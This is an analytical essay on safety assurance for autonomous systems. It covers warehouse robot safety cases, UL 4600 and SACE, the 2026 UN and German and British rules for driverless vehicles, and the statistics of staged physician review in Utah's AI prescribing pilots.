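Nobody has broken the stacking rule, which covers only the marked bays. The operating company's guarantee is still true, but the manufacturer's assumption that the cameras can see every walkway is now false. A robot is approaching the corner at 2 metres per second when the worker steps out 1 metre ahead. The robot travels that metre before it starts to brake, and hits the worker at full speed.

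The manufacturer could have prevented this by monitoring the assumption. If the software also checks whether the cameras can see the walkway's floor markings, it can treat a hidden area as unseen rather than empty. The robots then slow to 1 metre per second at that corner, and the shift leader gets a message. If slowing down adds 3 seconds and the robots pass the corner 400 times a night, the fleet loses a total of 20 minutes of work, so little that nobody has much reason to switch the safeguard off.

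The next morning, the company can move the pallets, extend the height limit to the whole floor or install another camera. It also has to correct its claim about "any shift" if nobody on the night shift is trained to approve a new layout. If several factories report the same problem, the manufacturer should revise its description of the intended use.

UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is an American standard that requires such monitoring through safety performance indicators, which compare a measurement with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that some indicators count harm that has already happened, while others are meant to give advance warning, and that a company may not rely on the first kind alone. In the factory, an early indicator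 might be the number of minutes per week that the cameras can't see a walkway. Depending on the risk, the response can range from slowing the robots to stopping the whole fleet.

However, an indicator within its threshold does not prove the claim. The cameras might detect every floor marking and still fail to detect a worker in an insulated jacket. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators too, by looking for losses that none of them predicted, but this would reveal the gap only after somebody had been hurt.

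### Where the system ends

Critics of whole-system assurance can object that the system has no natural boundary. The pallets arrived late because a lorry was delayed, perhaps by roadworks, and an analyst could keep tracing such causes until the budget ran out.

Contracts largely solve this problem. Each party treats everything outside its own part of the system as its environment and states what it needs from that environment. The operating company can ignore the roadworks, because it has to keep the walkways visible whatever makes a delivery late. McGeorge and Glomsrud apply the same idea to robotaxis that obstruct emergency services. The car's developers have to guarantee that the car stays within limits set by the city, such as keeping out of emergency lanes, but they don't have to analyse the whole fire service.

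But contracts list only the assumptions that someone has thought of. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that checking whether the list is complete takes strong knowledge of the technology in use. A manufacturer that has never seen the hall with full bays may not think to mention unmarked floor. A defender of the narrow boundary could fairly say that dividing the argument has replaced the problem of where to draw the boundary with the problem of completing a list. The list is still an improvement, because the operating company can read it and object to it.

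### Who is responsible for the gaps

If everyone from the manufacturer to the night-shift workers contributes to safety, each can blame the others after an accident. Dividing the safety argument counters this by giving every claim an owner. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposed a similar split for automated vehicles in Britain, with one safety case report from the manufacturer and another from the operator. In TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, the operator works out what it has to monitor from a document on the vehicle's safe use, so it knows these duties before the service starts.

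The pallets show that a divided safety argument can fail at the link between its parts. The manufacturer was responsible for the claim about detection and the operating company for the rule about marked bays, but neither had checked that the rule was enough to keep the walkways visible. McGeorge and Glomsrud assign such links to the larger system that contains both parts. In a factory, some person or company therefore has to be responsible for the combined argument. The operating company is the obvious choice because it controls the hall, but a small one may need to pay a specialist.

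### Evidence about people

Evidence about staff is usually weaker than evidence about brakes. A training certificate, for example, shows only that someone attended a course. Monitoring helps when a failure by staff leaves physical traces. Suppose pallets block the cameras' view on one night in 20. The cameras can record this every time, but an auditor who visits on ten random nights has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it, and one who visits only by day will certainly miss it.

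A camera cannot measure whether a shift leader feels free to stop the fleet when a customer is waiting, but outside assessors may be able to judge this in part. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of outside experts to assess the safety culture of nuclear facilities, meaning how an organisation and its members deal with safety concerns. A factory could hire assessors too, although staff may behave differently while being watched.

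*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats safety culture as a way of keeping a facility within its safe limits, not as a replacement for engineered barriers or an independent guarantee of safety. This seems right for the factory too. A good shift leader makes a tall stack less likely, but the robots should slow down even if the shift leader is bad.

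The evidence for divided arguments is also weak. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock, Adler and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there is little empirical proof of the value of safety cases, as with many engineering methods that are expensive to test. They also report that detailed safety cases for AI in machinery were not yet available, although ExamAI had recommended them three years earlier. The robot fleet example is therefore a plausible sketch that still needs a trial in a real factory.

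### What the argument costs

Dividing the argument can save work. Suppose the manufacturer needs 2,000 hours for its part and each factory's operator needs 200. For fifty factories, the total is 2,000 + 50 × 200 = 12,000 hours, compared with 110,000 if each operator prepared a complete argument.

But 200 hours is a lot for a company with five robots, and every new layout adds more. The current edition of UL 4600 is 291 pages long (UL, 2023). Adler and Kläs themselves recognise that auditors may disagree about an argument, companies want to protect trade secrets, few people have the necessary expertise, and checklists are cheaper. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposed giving the regulator summary reports because the full cases might be impractical to scrutinise. But a regulator who reads only summaries may not notice that a stacking rule leaves out part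 of the floor.

The narrow boundary also allows a cheaper design. The manufacturer could leave out the ceiling cameras and have every robot slow to 1 metre per second at every blind corner. If each trip passes ten corners and loses 3 seconds at each, 400 trips take an extra 200 minutes, less than half of one robot's eight-hour shift. One more robot would make up the lost time, and the safety of the corners would no longer depend on how the night shift stacks pallets. With 10,000 trips a night, the factory would need about ten more robots, and the cameras and the longer argument might be worth their cost. A company should make this comparison before writing a divided argument, because if the design does not need an assumption, nobody has to monitor it.

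### UL 4600 and SACE

For its argument, the manufacturer could draw on UL 4600 or the University of York's method, described in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). UL 4600, now in its third edition (March 2023), is mainly about road vehicles but uses a more general framework. York published version 1.1 of SACE in July 2026, mostly to revise the stage on verification.

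| | UL 4600 | SACE |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | Includes infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety | Developers model the surroundings and likely scenarios |
| Staff | Includes maintenance staff, but excludes people who drive or supervise the driving | Includes tasks shared with people and handovers to them |
| Safety culture | Has a clause on its role in reducing risk and highly recommends measuring it | Has no stage devoted to it |
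| After release | Requires monitoring throughout the product's life | Leaves operational safety management to other guidance |
| Fleets | Can treat a team of vehicles as one item | Concentrates on a single system |

UL 4600 uses the term "item" for the subject of a safety case, because a vehicle's safety may depend on things that engineers wouldn't normally count as part of the vehicle. The factory's cameras and floor markings would qualify as part of the item. But the standard is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not have covered how well Uber's operator in Tempe watched the road. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

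SACE gives more detailed guidance on describing the surroundings. In one example, the developers of an office robot list "walls" without specifying the material, and so overlook translucent walls that a laser scanner can't detect. Developers also compare the real situation with the machine's model of it. In the robot example, one of the combinations that lead to a collision is the one the pallets caused: an object is in the path, the robot's model doesn't include it, and the robot decides to continue at the same speed.

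A later stage of SACE deals with machines that leave the conditions their developers planned for. Developers have to show that the machine detects when this happens and reduces the risk, as the robots do when a floor marking disappears. One option is to hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. They add that people who rarely take over lose their skills and may override a machine that was behaving safely.

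Neither document would be enough for the factory. SACE would help the manufacturer find the tall stack before selling the fleet, and UL 4600 would help both companies notice it afterwards. The operator would still have to work out for itself how many people the night shift needs.

### York's human-centred perspective

Researchers at York, including Habli, who co-wrote SACE, have also criticised assurance for focusing too much on technology. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from the university's own assurance programme, in fields from healthcare to quarrying. Only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system.

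The exception concerned an AI system for the Welsh ambulance service. The researchers used observations and interviews to study six elements: people, tasks, tools, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. They based their recommendations for using the AI on how these elements interact. In the factory, such a study would probably have included a night with the late shift, and might have revealed the shortage of storage space.

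Preston and colleagues also object that developers use "human-centred" too loosely. One project applied the term to software that predicted how drivers would take over from an automated car. The project involved users, but the reviewers thought it was not based on an understanding of the wider system.

These projects rarely studied workplaces, but the review does not show that they missed hazards as a result. Preston and colleagues judged in hindsight where a wider study could have helped. Some projects, such as the one on satellites that detect wildfires, may also have been too early or too technical to need one. The human-centred assurance framework that York wants to add to SACE was still being planned, so companies could not yet use it to judge whether their evidence about staff was good enough.

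### What the law should specify

In their article for KAN, Adler and Kläs advise regulators to set the top-level claims of a safety argument and leave the details open. They explain that a lower-level requirement may be irrelevant to a particular product's argument, and can then restrict designers or add costs for no benefit. For example, a law requiring ceiling cameras to detect 99.9 per cent of people would be pointless for a fleet that slows down at every corner.

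ExamAI proposed two independent arguments that could serve as the top level of the safety argument. In one, the company shows that it has reduced the risk as far as practicable with the most effective combination of measures, given their costs and benefits. In the other, it provides numerical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. Both the fleet with cameras and the slower fleet could meet these requirements.

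EU law is already more detailed. Wolny and colleagues list the duties that the AI Act imposes on high-risk systems, including data governance, record-keeping and human oversight, and point out that the Act contains no argument for why meeting its requirements would make a product safe. The Act's risk categories can also depend on factors unrelated to danger. For example, a camera system that detects people and does not learn in use may count as high-risk only because no harmonised standard exists for it yet. These observations support Adler and Kläs, because a required top-level claim would at least make companies address safety directly.

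One argument against their advice is that a company could set itself an easy test. Koopman and Widen make a related criticism of UL 4600 in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which is that the creator of the safety case has to define "safe" and has a lot of latitude in doing so. Adler and Kläs partly avoid this problem because they want the law to set the top-level claims. But a law that required only "acceptably safe" systems would bring it back, so regulators would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

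Open arguments are also hard to judge consistently. Researchers disagree about how to structure them, and Wolny and colleagues doubt that following the available guidance is enough to ensure official assessors accept the result. A small manufacturer might prefer a checklist that costs more to satisfy but has a predictable outcome.

The history of steamboats provides a stronger reason for detailed rules. McGeorge and Glomsrud recount that 233 boiler explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Lawmakers made owners or captains responsible for the boilers, but accidents remained frequent because neither knew how to prevent them. Losses fell sharply only after engineers understood the explosions and authorities enforced standards based on calculations, which took almost a century.

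Setting a goal and naming someone responsible for it did not make boilers safe. But detailed rules written in 1820 would probably have required the wrong things, and engineers still understand neural network failures much less well than boiler failures. For now, this favours not prescribing how to argue that the factory's cameras are safe. Regulators could still require every manufacturer to calculate stopping distances, which engineers already know how to do.

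## Road vehicle law: the United Nations rules of 2026 and German technical supervision

Adler and Kläs advised regulators to set the top-level claims of a safety argument and leave the details open. The first global rules for driverless vehicles largely take this approach. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted them on 24 June 2026. They cover automated driving systems, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a person. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but it has a lot of freedom in how to show this.

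The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, even if a person has to take over when those conditions end. They do not apply to driver assistance such as lane keeping.

### One set of requirements under two treaties

The forum adopted the same technical requirements twice because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the global technical regulation as a non-binding template. *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (Vorano, 2026) reports that Canada, for instance, still has to write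 its own rules. China is basing its national rules on the template but adding more detailed provisions.

The forum entered the global technical regulation in its registry on the day of the vote, but Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted under the treaty unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027. That seems unlikely, since The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the parties took part in the vote and all of them supported the rules.

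### What manufacturers have to do

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, explains the main duties. A manufacturer needs a safety management system, which Uber did not have before the Tempe crash. The system must cover development, production, deployment and the vehicle's time on the road, with regular internal and external audits.

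The manufacturer also has to write a safety case. In it, the manufacturer describes the conditions the driving system is designed for, including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards and argues that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can cover far more situations than a track, but it can also misrepresent them, so the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible. The authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would let an assessor choose scenarios outside the conditions the system is designed for. Under the same draft, manufacturers should not rely only on engineers when testing how people use the system.

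Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report these to the authorities and update its hazard analysis with what it learns.

The vehicle must detect and respond to relevant objects, obey traffic law, give its user clear feedback and record safety data. The draft states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical performance thresholds. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on pass/fail tests.

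Much of the regulation therefore concerns the manufacturer's organisation, which makes it considerably broader than ISO 21448. However, if a taxi company buys its cars from someone else, the rules affect it mainly through the manufacturer's assumptions about it in the safety case.

Carmakers may also buy the driving system from a supplier. In October 2026 Britain presented a paper on approving such systems separately from the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the expected benefits, such as avoiding repeated assessments when one system goes into several vehicle types. It also summarises the problems: the requirements are hard to split, companies may withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility may become unclear. Much the same problems arose in the factory, where the pallets caused a failure in the gap between two parties' arguments.

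### Remote assistance as unfinished business

The San Francisco blackout showed how much a robotaxi service can depend on remote staff. The UN regulation uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The drafting group listed remote assistance among the matters that the original rules did not address.

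Another British paper from October 2026 sorts remote support into four kinds:

- Remote termination disables the driving system until someone lifts the block.
- Remote fleet management means observing vehicles without driving them.
- Remote assistance means giving information to a system that continues to drive, as Waymo's agents do.
- Remote driving means that a distant person performs the driving task, as Tesla's operators can at low speed.

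The paper proposes agreeing on definitions first and possibly adding requirements later, including for what a vehicle does when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Such a requirement would address what went wrong in San Francisco. But the group that will work on it was due to first meet on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft proposals.

In the meantime, an assessor can still ask about remote staff. The regulation has a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic, and a fleet that waits at dark junctions for answers from remote staff could plausibly violate it. Testing one car would not reveal the problem, because one car would get its answer within seconds. The draft guidance also allows manufacturers to use remote intervention to follow instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. A safety case can therefore depend on remote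 staff whose work the rules do not yet define.

EU law goes slightly further. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) amended its approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must now make arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the driving system, including service providers where relevant, so that the safety management system meets the requirements. A company that supplies remote agents would probably count as a service provider. But the amendment exempts some aspects of vehicle operation, so it may not cover how many agents are on duty.

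In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders, but the agency is collecting comments until at least July 2027.

### How German law divides the duties

Germany gave remote staff a legal role five years before the UN vote. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, and section 1f of the act divides the duties among three parties.

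The manufacturer assesses the risks, protects the vehicle against attacks on its electronics, declares that it meets the legal requirements and offers training to the people who will operate it. The holder, the person or company that keeps the vehicle, maintains it and makes sure someone carries out technical supervision. The technical supervisor is a human being who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or switch off the driving function.

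Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle proposes this manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to allow it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", usually by stopping somewhere safe. The supervisor must then contact any passengers immediately and take steps to keep traffic safe.

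This is similar to Waymo's remote assistance, but German law also makes the holder responsible for ensuring that supervision is provided. A company in Waymo's position would be responsible for its remote staff as the holder and for its software as the manufacturer. However, section 1f does not limit the number of vehicles per supervisor, so the law could still allow a company to plan its staffing for an ordinary day.

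When an authority decides whether to approve an operating area, it can ask about local surroundings such as fire stations, schools and tram lines, which a manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle type may know nothing about.

The law's safety standard is less clear than its division of duties. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found contradictions in the wording of the German rules. One provision of the implementing regulation forbids driverless vehicles from posing any danger to life and limb. Another allows danger that does not significantly exceed the general risk of local traffic. The rules for test cases require evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore satisfy the second provision but not the first or the test-case rules.

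The regulation also fails to distinguish hazards caused by faults from hazards that arise without them. At intersections, a vehicle must keep a time to collision of more than three seconds, or a gap of about 42 metres at a closing speed of 50 km/h. Manufacturers that deviate from this can refer to ISO 26262 for their safety evaluation. But ISO 26262 covers faults, and a vehicle can misjudge a gap without any fault. Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 would be the right standard.

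They also criticise a rule that someone must immediately remove a vehicle from traffic if its minimal-risk state creates a hazard, which they consider contradictory because even a minimal-risk state involves some risk. They are right about the wording, but the duty is sensible because a robotaxi that has stopped to protect its passengers may be blocking an ambulance, and somebody has to be responsible for moving it.

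### The British act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also separates responsibility for the vehicle from responsibility for the service. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The act provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over the driving.

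Under the act, a vehicle travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard". The government must publish principles for judging this, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The act also makes it an offence to give false or misleading information about safety, and the offence is aggravated if death or serious injury occurs. This penalty matters because in-service reporting works only if companies are honest. Cruise, for example, filed a false report after its car dragged a woman along a street.

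Nolte and colleagues considered this the most consistent of the laws they reviewed, but noted that the detailed regulations were still missing. Without those details, the act has fewer provisions that could conflict with each other.

| Law | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Manufacturer | Run an audited safety management system, write a safety case, test, monitor and report |
| | Authority or designated assessor | Review the safety case and check the evidence |
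| | Remote assistants | No defined role yet |
| Germany | Manufacturer | Assess risks, secure the vehicle, declare compliance, offer training |
| | Holder | Maintain the vehicle and ensure that technical supervision takes place |
| | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres, switch the function off, respond when the vehicle stops |
| | Authorities | Approve the vehicle and its operating area |
| United Kingdom | Authorised self-driving entity | Answer for how the vehicle drives |
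| | Licensed operator | Oversee journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle |
| | Government | Publish safety principles, authorise vehicles and license operators |

### Safety as a set of constraints

All these laws compare driverless vehicles with human drivers in some way. Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this comparison is not enough. In their example, a new driving system halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people used to die each year, 15 of them pedestrians, 50 would now die, 30 of them pedestrians. The average risk is lower, but pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the technology, are in more danger.

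Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting all safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. One constraint would usually limit overall risk to an acceptable level. Others might limit the risk to a particular group or forbid a vehicle from breaking traffic law even when doing so seems harmless. One driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and NHTSA treated this as a safety defect. Koopman and Widen think many people would still consider such a system unreasonably risky even if a study found that rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions.

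They also define risk more broadly, as the probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to stakeholders. Losses include damage to property and the environment, harm to animals and "negative societal externalities", such as a stopped robotaxi blocking a fire engine. ISO 26262 counts only physical injury or damage to people as harm.

Like McGeorge and Glomsrud's contracts, constraints can replace some analysis of the wider system. For example, designers can program a vehicle to pull out of the way whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the software detects no risk of a collision. They can also make it avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

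Deciding which constraints should be absolute is difficult. In the example of the pedestrians, forbidding the new system would protect 15 pedestrians a year but result in the deaths of 65 other people. A regulator might do better to allow the system on condition that the company reduces the danger to pedestrians by a fixed date. Stakeholders' constraints can also conflict, and the definition does not specify whose should prevail. For instance, residents might want robotaxis off side streets while the fire service wants them off main roads.

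### Whether safety needs a new definition

Nolte and colleagues agree that engineers should consider more than physical harm, but they think existing definitions of risk allow this. The most general one, from the risk management standard ISO 31000, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Technical standards usually narrow this to the probability and severity of harm. Engineers can keep that formula and broaden "harm" to include violations of things people value, such as mobility or obedience to the law. On this view, Koopman and Widen's new term "loss" mostly describes the effects of harm and complicates the terminology.

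The two approaches can also lead to different decisions. People rank their values, so Nolte and colleagues expect developers to trade them off against each other. For example, a car that stopped at every shadow would injure few people but be useless as transport. Koopman and Widen's constraints would rule out certain trade-offs from the start.

Nolte and colleagues are right that the existing formula can accommodate wider values. But Koopman and Widen anticipate this reply and answer it well. A company that wants to comply cheaply has an incentive to read every definition as narrowly as possible. If a standard permits a broad reading of "harm" but does not require it, such a company will probably not choose it.

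Nolte and colleagues found that neither the older UN regulation on automated lane keeping nor the EU's 2022 approval rules define safety or risk. German and British law do not define them either. The UN and EU rules define only when a risk is "unreasonable", which is when it is higher than with a competent and careful human driver. They do not specify what to measure in that comparison. Accident statistics are an obvious measure, but a manufacturer could also compare traffic violations or disruption to traffic.

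These laws already contain some of the wider values as separate requirements. The German rules protect traffic flow, the British act mentions inconvenience to the public, and the new UN regulation addresses disruption to traffic. A regulator can therefore protect an ambulance's route without first settling the definition of safety, but it must make the requirement specific, for example by stating how quickly a company has to move a stranded car.

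Each extension also raises the question of where to stop. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed counting animals as road users in the UN rules. Others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further. Koopman and Widen's definition would count harm to animals as a loss, but it allows such losses to be given very little weight.

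### What an audit can show

The UN rules depend heavily on audits partly because a new manufacturer has little other evidence. Suppose it tests 100 cars for 50,000 miles each without a crash that causes serious injury or death. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, those 5 million miles show only that the rate of such crashes is below about 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times the rate of 0.21 for human drivers in Waymo's comparison. The manufacturer would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it had matched that rate, and until then a regulator has good reason to examine how the company works.

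Evidence from other industries gives this approach some support. In a 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Matthew Thomas concluded that safety management systems seem to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. But he found few good studies, and it was unclear which parts of a system mattered most. Companies that run their safety management well may also have been more careful to begin with.

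A system can have complete safety paperwork and an outside reviewer's approval and still have a serious hazard. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An independent adviser had approved the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that a careful safety case would have been the best opportunity to find its dangerous design flaws. One disaster does not show how often approved safety cases miss such hazards.

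The guidance for the UN rules may make this problem worse. In July 2026 the drafting group considered a proposal to delete the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training, and to focus instead on whether they have and maintain training plans. A related proposal, meant to streamline the text according to its stated reason, would replace "effective communication channels" with "the existence of communication channels". Auditors can check existence more consistently than effectiveness. But Uber had rules against using phones, so it would have passed an audit that checked only whether such rules existed.

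According to another British paper, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a related objection to draft approval rules. It did not consider an audit enough to show that a vehicle follows another country's traffic rules, and wanted tests on that country's roads.

Auditors can learn more by watching a company carry out its plans than by reading them. They could ask a robotaxi company to run a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars request help within five minutes, and measure how long the last car takes to get it. This would test staffing, software and managers' decisions together, without waiting for another blackout.

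Early indicators from the vehicles can also help before many crashes have happened. The European Commission told the UN drafting group about research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Frequent close following by a fleet would therefore give some warning. But this measure would not have detected the shortage of remote agents in San Francisco, because a stationary car does not follow other vehicles too closely.

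As a fleet covers more miles, regulators should rely more on its results and less on audits, except for rare events that affect the whole fleet. Drills and audits will still matter for those events, even if a company has an excellent crash rate.

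## AI prescribing in Utah: loosening human review in stages

Utah is testing whether good results can gradually replace close oversight in medicine, as they could for robotaxis. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Doctors approve every prescription at first, then check fewer as the evidence builds.

Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The state hopes to learn whether the rule should change. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it is not an endorsement and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

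### How the acne pilot works

Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI then chooses from a short list of treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* names tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples, all applied to the skin. "Hard stops" in the software prevent the AI from prescribing to anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

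The state's description of the three stages differs from the one in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the AI has issued them |
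| 3 | A physician checks a sample every week | Physicians check at least 10% every month |

KSL likewise reports a second stage of about 500 patients after the first 100. The state also requires at least 95 per cent agreement between physicians and the AI, and no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases" before reviews become retrospective. The first 100 patients could supply that many cases only if Nolla counted repeat prescriptions. The binding version of these requirements is the safety protocol in Nolla's proposal, which the contract incorporates.

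### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports a price of $4 per renewal. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes similar stages, with live review for the first 250 patients and review afterward for the next 1,000.

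| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the diagnosis | A doctor, beforehand | The AI |
| Drugs | Up to about 200, for chronic conditions | A few acne treatments for the skin |
| Approval before issue | First 250 renewals in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Long-term check | About 10% of renewals | A sample, at least 10% by the state's account |

The risk depends on the drug as well as on whether the prescription is new or a renewal. Mistakenly renewing flecainide, a heart medicine that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, could do far more harm than newly prescribing an unsuitable acne cream. Doctronic's original drug list included flecainide, but the state has since removed it.

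In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot because they worried that the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it did not address the board's concern about the later phases. The board has since set up a working group that discusses proposals with the office.

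The state's evidence from that pilot is limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as posing minor-to-moderate risk at worst, but an outside team had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

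### What 100 cases without an error can show

Suppose physicians check 100 prescriptions and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3 per cent

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

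| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. But an AI that made a serious error in one case in 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of making none in the first 100 cases. Even an error rate of 0.6 per cent would mean about 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients.

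These bounds hold only if reviewers detect every serious error. If they detect only half, the bounds double to about 6 per cent after 100 cases and 1.2 per cent after 500. A second physician helps, but two people looking at the same poor photograph may miss the same thing. Reviewers may also become complacent, like the test operator in Tempe, after approving hundreds of sensible recommendations.

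Nolla could measure this by secretly adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers caught 40 out of 50, their detection rate would probably be between 66 and 90 per cent, and the state could adjust the bounds accordingly.

The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. Suppose only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see. Even if all 100 prescriptions are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for patients with dark skin is 45 per cent. Utah has already dealt with a similar problem in the renewal pilot. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, of which only a handful might have been for a rarely used type of drug. Now it needs 250 in each drug group. Nolla could apply the same rule to skin tones or types of acne.

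Finally, the software has to stay the same. If Nolla changes how the AI analyses photographs after patient 300, the first 300 cases are weaker evidence about the new version.

The 95 per cent threshold measures how often clinicians agree with the AI, not how often it makes serious errors. Five disagreements in 100 cases might all be about which of two suitable creams to use, or one might be about a patient who should have seen a doctor. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is also compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations, and Doctronic claimed 99 per cent in Deseret News (2026). Such figures are more informative if clinicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, since otherwise they may go along with it.

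Sampling in the third stage detects common errors well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of them seriously wrong, and physicians check a random 10 per cent. They have a 59 per cent chance of seeing none of the five. But if an update made the AI choose the wrong drug for one patient in ten, a month's sample of 100 would contain about ten mistakes.

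### The people and organisations around the app

Reviewers see what the app recorded when it chose the treatment. Other people can notice problems that appear later or elsewhere:

| Who | What they can notice | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Burning skin, no improvement, a new pregnancy | Report it at a weekly check-in or ask for a doctor |
| Pharmacist | A conflict with the patient's other medicines | Call a licensed professional at the company |
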